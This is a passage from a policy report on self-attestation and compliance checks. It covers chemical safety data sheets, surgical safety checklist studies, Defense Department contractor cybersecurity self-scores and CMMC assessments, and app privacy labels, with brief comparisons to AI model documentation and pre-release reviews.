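ECHA also wants customers to check the sheets they receive and report problems. Marko Sušnik of SMEunited, which represents small businesses, said on the podcast that a chemical with a bad sheet is "basically broken" and that the buyer should complain. This could work well for a large manufacturer with its own chemists, but the cleaning company with its drain cleaner may have no one who would notice a bad sheet.

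### From the sheet to the worker

Even a correct sheet protects workers only if someone acts on it. In 2011–12, inspectors found that workers formally had access to the relevant information in 93% of the companies they checked, but the figure fell to 79% when they looked more closely at access in practice. They confirmed that companies had put the recommended safety measures in place at 69% of 664 sites. Not all of the remaining 31% broke the rules, because some of the new duties had not yet taken effect. The inspected companies make chemical mixtures, so they probably understand the sheets better than most of their customers do.

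Workers often struggle to understand warnings much simpler than a 16-section document. *Review of the Literature on Determinants of Chemical Hazard Information Recall* describes a South African study in which only three of twelve warning symbols were understood by more than half of workers. The skull and crossbones was the best understood, at 81%. In another South African study, of 115 farm workers, only one of ten pictograms on pesticide labels was understood by more than half. The review gives lack of training as a likely cause.

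American officials had noticed the problem by 1995, when the workplace safety regulator asked NACOSH, its advisory committee, for ways to simplify the sheets, cut paperwork and train workers better. Simplifying the sheets is difficult because their readers need different information. A toxicologist needs test results, while a cleaner needs to know which gloves to wear. A sheet can protect a cleaner who can't understand it, as long as the employer uses it to provide the right gloves and instructions.

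### Nineteen items and three pauses

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has no such distant reader. Its users are the people in the operating room, who answer its 19 items aloud at three points:

- **Sign in**, before anaesthesia. The team confirms the patient's identity, the operation and any allergies, and checks that a pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, is working.
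- **Time out**, before the first cut. Everyone gives their name and role. The surgeon describes the critical steps and the expected blood loss, and the team confirms that the patient has had antibiotics within the past hour if they are needed.
- **Sign out**, before the patient leaves. A nurse confirms aloud that the needles, sponges and instruments are all accounted for, and the team discusses the patient's recovery.

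A surgical checklist can help even if nobody reads it afterwards. A surgeon who has to state the expected blood loss has a reason to think about it, and a nurse who has already spoken once may find it easier to speak up later.

In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (2009), Haynes, Weiser and colleagues tested a surgical checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and the complication rate from 11.0% to 7.0%.

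The researchers also recorded whether teams took six measurable safety steps, such as counting sponges and giving antibiotics on time. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34.2% to 56.7%. But the hospitals where this share rose most were not the ones where complications fell most:

| Hospital | Patients who received all six steps | Patients with complications |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.1% → 94.2% | 11.6% → 7.0% |
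| 2 | 3.6% → 55.3% | 7.8% → 6.3% |
| 3 | 30.8% → 51.0% | 13.5% → 9.7% |
| 4 | 67.1% → 63.7% | 7.5% → 5.5% |
| 5 | 0.0% → 0.0% | 21.4% → 5.5% |
| 6 | 1.4% → 18.1% | 10.1% → 9.7% |
| 7 | 46.7% → 92.1% | 12.4% → 8.0% |
| 8 | 0.0% → 51.7% | 6.1% → 3.6% |

Hospital 5's teams never completed all six steps, but they gave antibiotics properly to 96.2% of patients, up from 29.8%, which probably helps explain why surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. Hospital 1's results are harder to explain, because its teams were already taking nearly all the steps. Better communication might account for the fall in complications there, but so might chance, or extra care by staff who knew about the study. The overall result held whether or not a data collector was in the room, but this doesn't rule out extra care, since staff could know about the study without being watched.

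### The same form across Ontario

The checklist spread quickly. Harvard Gazette's *Surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications by more than one third* (2009) reports that four countries had set up nationwide programmes by the time the study came out. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist.

Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared surgical outcomes at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after they adopted checklists. Deaths fell from 0.71% of 109,341 operations to 0.65% of 106,370, and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant.

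The Ontario result rules out a large effect on deaths but not a modest one. The 95% confidence interval runs from 20% lower odds of death to 3% higher, so a fall by nearly half, as in the eight hospitals, is very unlikely. But if the fall from 0.71% to 0.65% was real, it meant about 60 fewer deaths in three months. To reliably detect a 10% fall from a starting rate of 0.7%, a study would need roughly 200,000 operations in each period, about twice as many as Ontario had.

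### Why the results differed

One explanation is that the earlier study exaggerated the effect. It compared the same hospitals before and after they introduced the checklist, with no comparison group, and its result for deaths is based on roughly two dozen fewer deaths than expected. Urbach and colleagues also point out that hospitals with good results are more likely to publish them. Their study had no comparison group either, but it included nearly every hospital in the province, so disappointing results could not go unreported.

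Ontario's patients also had less to gain on average. About 61% of the operations were day surgery, and a fifth were on the eyes. In the eight-hospital study, the fall in deaths was statistically significant only in the poorer countries. But lower risk can't be the whole explanation, because Ontario's inpatients had a higher death rate before the checklist was introduced (1.71%) than patients in the eight hospitals, and the fall to 1.58% was still not significant.

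The remaining explanation is that teams ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, and a coordinator, often an operating-room nurse, typically decided whether it was complete. The safety researcher Lucian Leape, who wrote an editorial on the study, doubted such figures, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*.

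If a properly performed checklist cut deaths by 47%, as in the eight hospitals, and Ontario's teams performed it properly in a fifth of operations, deaths would fall by about 9%, close to what Urbach and colleagues observed. But a much weaker checklist that every team performed properly would produce the same result, and the Ontario data can't show which explanation is correct.

### What observers saw in the operating room

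Evidence from elsewhere makes the reported figures hard to believe. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where the checklist was compulsory but teams fully completed it in only 39% of operations. Compared with patients treated before the checklist was introduced, those with a fully completed checklist had much lower odds of death, but those with a partly completed one did not. Most of this difference probably comes from which patients got a full checklist. A team rushing to save a patient who is bleeding heavily is more likely to skip items, and that patient is also more likely to die.

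Colorado hospitals reported that using the checklist was standard practice, but a statewide survey suggested otherwise. Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues therefore sent trained observers to 854 operations at ten hospitals (*Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, 2015). The observers recorded each item separately, and compliance fell short and differed between surgical specialties. At an Ethiopian hospital, teams used the checklist in 39.7% of 282 operations (Melekie and Getahun, *Compliance with Surgical Safety Checklist completion in the operating room*, 2015).

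None of these observers worked in Ontario, so they can't show how surgical teams there behaved. Staff may also perform better while someone is watching, in which case ordinary practice is worse than the observers recorded.

### The work around the checklist

Each of the eight hospitals in the original study introduced the checklist with a local leader and the support of its management. The researchers told these leaders where their hospitals were falling short, and local teams trained staff with lectures, written materials or direct guidance. Three hospitals also began giving antibiotics in the operating room instead of on the wards, where delays were common, a change that a hospital copying only the checklist would have missed.

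According to Urbach and colleagues, the other studies that found a large effect had either combined the checklist with extensive team training or used a broader set of checklists covering the patient's whole stay. Ontario did not require team training, but 97 of its 101 hospitals said they had used a special intervention or educational programme, so offering staff some instruction was evidently not enough. Extensive training might also save lives without a checklist, and studies that introduce both at once can't separate the two effects.

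Later projects have concentrated on getting teams to perform the checks:

- In an Austrian university hospital, independent observers followed teams through all three pauses and wrote a report on possible improvements for each audit day, as Sendlhofer, Lumenta and colleagues (2018), in *Reality check of using the surgical safety checklist*, describe.
- In Rawalpindi, Gul, Nazir and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical safety checklist compliance*, watched operations before and after training the staff, then asked them what got in the way.

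Projects like these can show whether teams do more of the checks, which Ontario's public figures could not show, but they are far too small to detect a change in deaths.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Most AI documents, like safety data sheets, describe a product to someone who did not make it. They also share the copying problem, since developers reuse model cards for modified models. But the paint maker has legal rules for classifying a mixture from its ingredients, while a vendor has no comparable rule for using the underlying model's card to calculate how safe a chatbot will be.

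A review before a model's release is more like a surgical checklist than a safety data sheet. The people responsible for testing, security and the product could go through the items together, and any of them could raise a problem while there was still time to delay the release. But many items on surgical checklists are steps that earlier research had already shown to work, such as giving antibiotics on time. Developers have much less evidence about which tests prevent harm, so an AI checklist carries a greater risk of means–ends decoupling, in which teams complete the items without making the model safer.

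It would also be harder to tell whether an AI checklist worked. Researchers still disagree about the surgical checklist's effect, even though hospitals perform millions of similar operations and record who dies. A leading developer releases a handful of major models a year and may never learn of much of the harm they cause. For now, an observer would learn more from sitting in on the review meeting than from the company's own count of completed checklists.

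## Cybersecurity clauses and app privacy labels

For years, the US Defense Department relied on its contractors' signatures as assurance that they protected sensitive military information. Apple and Google let app developers describe their own data collection on a standard form. Both are self-attestations, meaning suppliers' own statements with no outside check. Auditors have since examined some contractors' networks, and researchers have recorded what data apps send, so we can check some of these statements.

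### What the defence clause requires

A machine shop that makes parts for a fighter jet may keep the drawings on its office computers. The drawings aren't classified, but a foreign military would still want them. The Defense Department protects such information through a standard contract clause, *252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024).

The clause refers to security measures for the shop's computers in SP 800-171, a publication of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), rather than listing them. Revision 2 has 110 controls, such as limiting what each employee can open and installing security fixes promptly. The standard version of the clause applies whichever revision is in force when the government invites bids, so a new revision could change what thousands of contractors must do. A later order tied the requirement to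 Revision 2, according to ND-ISAC's *Class Deviation*.

If the shop discovers a cyber incident, it must report the incident within 72 hours and keep copies of the affected systems for at least 90 days. If it sends the drawings to another company for heat treatment, it must put the same clause in that contract "without alteration, except to identify the parties". The heat-treatment company must do the same with its own subcontractors. As in the final American clause for buying AI, the duty passes to each company that receives the data.

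Contractors had until the end of 2017 to put the controls in place. The clause gives the department access to a contractor's equipment for forensic analysis, but it doesn't provide for routine inspections. A contractor could therefore sign it and do little, and the department might not find out until after a breach.

The DoD Office of Inspector General examined this in its *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019). According to a summary by NDIA, a defence industry association, *DoD OIG Releases Report on Audit of Contractor CUI Controls*, contracting offices had failed to verify the controls. They also had no procedures for tracking which contractors held the information, so the department could not know how much of it was on contractors' networks or whether it was safe.

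In a 2022 audit, the DoD Office of Inspector General again found missing controls. Five contractors did not automatically restrict removable media such as USB sticks, four left long-inactive user accounts open, two did not encrypt their workstations' hard drives, and one had no incident response plan. These counts are too small to estimate an industry-wide rate, but the missing controls were basic. The auditors attributed the problems to contracting officers who had not verified compliance.

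### How contractors score themselves

In September 2020, the department issued a rule requiring contracting officers to check that contractors had assessed themselves. A contractor covered by the clause now needs a score no more than three years old to win a contract. The contractor usually calculates the score itself and enters it in a government database.

*score = 110 − points for each missing control*

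Each missing control subtracts 5, 3 or 1 points, depending on how much it matters. Suppose the machine shop has no multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login (5 points). It also lets staff open files they don't need (3 points) and leaves old accounts active (1 point). Its score is 110 − 9 = 101. A contractor with no controls would score −203.

The weights make the score more informative than a count of controls, but the score still doesn't show which controls are missing. It also depends on how strict the assessor is. A half-finished control generally earns nothing, so a contractor can raise its score by treating unfinished work as done.

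This can happen without any intent to deceive. The Cyber AB (2026), the nonprofit that accredits outside assessors, had to meet the same controls on its own network. It admits that its self-assessments "lacked the necessary rigor" of the practice and government assessments that followed. It points out that IT staff have a conflict of interest, because any gap they report to their managers may look like their own failure. The organisation has an interest in promoting outside assessment, but its explanation is plausible and the admission reflects poorly on it.

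### When someone checks the score

Some self-scores have been very wrong. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defence contractor, gave itself 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was −142. MORSECORP did not correct its score until June 2023, after receiving a government subpoena, and in 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the case, according to the Justice Department's announcement.

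In June 2026, the department settled with another contractor, Logzone, which had given itself a nearly perfect score that a Defense Department audit found wildly inaccurate. Logzone paid about $500,000, according to Washington Technology's *CMMC suspension caught industry off guard, but the reasons did not* (2026).

The government brings these cases under the False Claims Act, which lets it recover up to three times its losses from a company that knowingly makes a false claim for payment. Employees who know of the fraud can also sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. The law therefore gives people inside a company a reason to check its statements, although it does not cover honest mistakes.

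The settlements show that the gaps can be large, but not how common they are. They also allow a rough estimate of the deterrent. Contractors in one survey spent an average of $155,204 a year on complying with the defence rules. A contractor that skipped this work for three years, the maximum life of a score, would save about $466,000. If the penalty were $500,000, as it was for Logzone, skipping the work would save money on average unless the chance of being caught was above about 93%. With a penalty the size of MORSECORP's, a chance of about 10% would be enough to deter it. These figures leave out legal costs, lost contracts and the value of the security itself, which all strengthen the case for doing the work.

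CyberSheath, a company that sells compliance services, commissioned the survey, which covered 302 contractors. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reports that their average self-score rose from 33 in 2025 to 51 in 2026. A contractor with a score of 51 lacks at least 13 of the 110 controls by its own account, more than eight years after the deadline. A score of 51 is also well below the 88 points that BDO's *CMMC Phase II Rollout Suspension* gives as the minimum for conditional status at the level that covers all 110 controls.

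As scores rose, contractors became less confident in them. The share who were extremely or very confident that their score was accurate fell from 94% in 2024 to 89% in 2025 and 65% in 2026. The 2026 interviews took place in May, when contractors still expected outside assessments to begin that November. That expectation may have led them to check their own answers more carefully, though a change in who responded could also explain some of the fall.

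### Certification by outside assessors

Those assessments were part of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which has three levels under the final rule (Federal Register, 2024). At Level 1, contractors with only basic contract information assess themselves. At Level 2, contractors with more sensitive information must meet the 110 controls. At Level 3, government assessors check the most sensitive work.

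The requirements began to appear in contracts in November 2025, starting with self-assessment. DefenseScoop reports that outside assessment at Level 2 was due to follow in November 2026, and government assessment at Level 3 a year later.

Many contractors were assessed before they had to be. By July 2025, 269 of 277 completed assessments (97%) had been successful, according to ISI Defense's *Cyber AB Monthly Data* (2025). The first companies to apply were probably the best prepared, so this doesn't mean that 97% of all contractors met the controls. Some will also have fixed their gaps before the assessor arrived, an improvement the pass rate doesn't measure. The Cyber AB, for example, paid for a practice assessment before its official one.

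By February 2026, 932 contractors had a final or conditional certificate, according to Elevate Consult's *CMMC Town Hall Reveals Critical Level 2 Updates for Defense Contractors*. The Cyber AB put the number at about 2,000 in August. That was only 2.5% of the roughly 80,000 companies the department expected to need one, according to Poireault (2026), *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors*.

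Contractors gained nearly 180 certificates a month between February and August. The Cyber AB expected to have enough assessors by the end of 2028. To certify the remaining 78,000 contractors by then, the 110 or so assessment firms would have had to complete almost 2,800 assessments a month, or about 25 each. The Cyber AB may have been right that capacity would keep growing, but it would have needed to grow about sixteenfold.

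### The department suspends the outside check

On 13 July 2026, the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, suspended the outside assessments four months before they were due to become compulsory. The department's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) attributes the suspension to "prohibitive compliance costs" and keeps the self-assessments and the security clause in force. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026) reports that contracting officers had to remove outside-assessment requirements from both new and existing contracts. For now, the department relies on contractors' self-assessments and a few government assessments.

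How much this saves depends on which costs one counts. *DOD Pauses CMMC 2.0 Implementation* quotes the federal Small Business Administration's claim that certification could cost a company almost $600,000. PreVeil, which sells security software, puts the outside assessment alone at $30,000 to $50,000, or 5 to 8% of that. Much of the rest pays for security measures that the government has required of contractors since 2017. CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* notes that some critics confuse the cost of the assessment with other compliance costs.

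Contractors' comments support this distinction. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the department received over 1,100 responses to its request for views, and that more than half supported the suspension. But Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause* recounts that internal summaries of 997 responses frequently mention software licences, specialised systems, documentation and uncertainty about which information needs protection. Some respondents also objected to the price of the outside assessment. For a small shop with one modest defence contract, $30,000 may well make the contract not worth having. However, the suspension saves that shop the assessment fee but leaves it with most of its other costs, and the department loses its main way of checking whether larger contractors' scores are true.

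Outside assessment also creates extra work. The Cyber AB describes organizations writing policies in the wording recommended for passing and carrying out exercises "solely to satisfy assessment expectations". It found most of this documentation much less useful than multi-factor authentication, access limits, monitoring and prompt patching. Outside assessment therefore made scores harder to invent, but it also encouraged work done only to pass. A shorter assessment focused on the most important controls could reduce the cost and the paperwork.

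By late October, a task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Hive Systems says the options include clearer guidance for assessors, recognition of work done under other security standards, and a narrower restart of outside assessment. DoD had not approved any of them.

MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that most contractors in a survey by the assessment firm Redspin had a certificate or were still working towards one. Companies that answer an assessor's survey are probably keener on certification than most. Still, contractors have a legal reason to check their scores. Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* warns that the risk of a False Claims Act case remains, and may be higher now that self-assessment is the main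 form of verification.

None of these figures shows whether certified contractors lose less information to hackers. The department could start to find out by comparing contractors' scores and certificates with the incident reports they must file within 72 hours. The comparison would need care, because a contractor with good monitoring will notice attacks that another misses and may therefore report more.

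### Privacy labels on apps

An app is much easier to check than a defence contractor's network, because anyone can install it and record what it sends. Apple has required privacy labels in its App Store since December 2020, and Google introduced a similar form in 2022. Developers state which kinds of data their app collects and why, and the store displays the answers before people download the app.

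In *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest* (2022), Koch and colleagues put recognisable data on test phones and opened 1,687 apps from the German App Store but did not interact with them. At least 276 of the apps (16%) sent data that their labels did not declare. The true share is probably higher, since many apps collect more once a person logs in and starts using them. Koch and colleagues concluded that Apple had not validated the labels when it approved the apps.

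Studies that compare apps' privacy labels with their privacy policies find many mismatches. Jain and colleagues (2023) used their software, ATLAS, to examine 354,725 iPhone apps. Fewer than a third had both a label and an accessible policy, and 88% of those had at least one possible discrepancy. Mozilla's *See No Evil* (2023) compared what 40 popular apps reported on Google's form with their privacy policies and found discrepancies in nearly 80%.

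These percentages are not error rates for the labels. The ATLAS classifier was 91.3% accurate, so if it made ten independent judgements about an app, it would get at least one wrong about 60% of the time. A policy may also reserve the right to collect data that the app never collects. Mozilla partly blamed Google's definitions, under which a developer that passes data to a "service provider" does not have to declare it as shared. A correctly completed form can therefore still mislead users.

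Many label errors seem to be honest mistakes. For *Understanding Challenges for Developers to Create Accurate Privacy Nutrition Labels*, Li and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed 12 developers as they created labels for their own apps. The developers misunderstood Apple's terms and often did not know what data the third-party code in their apps collected. Some declared data they did not collect, which would make no sense as a deception. Better guidance could help these developers, but it would have done little for a contractor that already knew its score was wrong.

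In 2024, Apple tried to address the problem of third-party code by beginning to require privacy manifests, files in which the makers of certain widely used components list the data they collect. App developers no longer have to guess what those components collect, but an error in one manifest can now spread to the privacy label of every app that uses the component.

The labels do not seem to have led developers to remove tracking code, at least at first. Kollnig and colleagues (2022), in *Goodbye Tracking?*, compared versions of 1,759 apps from before and after Apple's new privacy rules and found about the same number of tracking libraries. Apple also began requiring apps to ask permission before tracking people, and this did stop apps from reading the phone's advertising identifier without consent. The phone enforces that rule, whereas the label depends on what the developer writes. American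 regulators can treat a false privacy statement as deceptive, but no one has measured how that threat affects the accuracy of labels.

### European wording in American privacy policies

Copied privacy text can also give people rights they did not have before. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, in effect since 2018, lets people get a copy of their personal data and, in many cases, have it deleted. *Filling the Void* (Davis and Marotta-Wurgler, 2024) studies how the law's terms have spread into American firms' privacy policies. An American company that copies a promise to delete data on request offers its customers something valuable, even if no law required it to.

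The promise also has some legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission can take action against a company that breaks its own privacy policy. But the text of a policy can't show whether the company keeps the promise. Researchers could find out by opening accounts, asking for the data to be deleted and then requesting a copy of whatever the company still holds.
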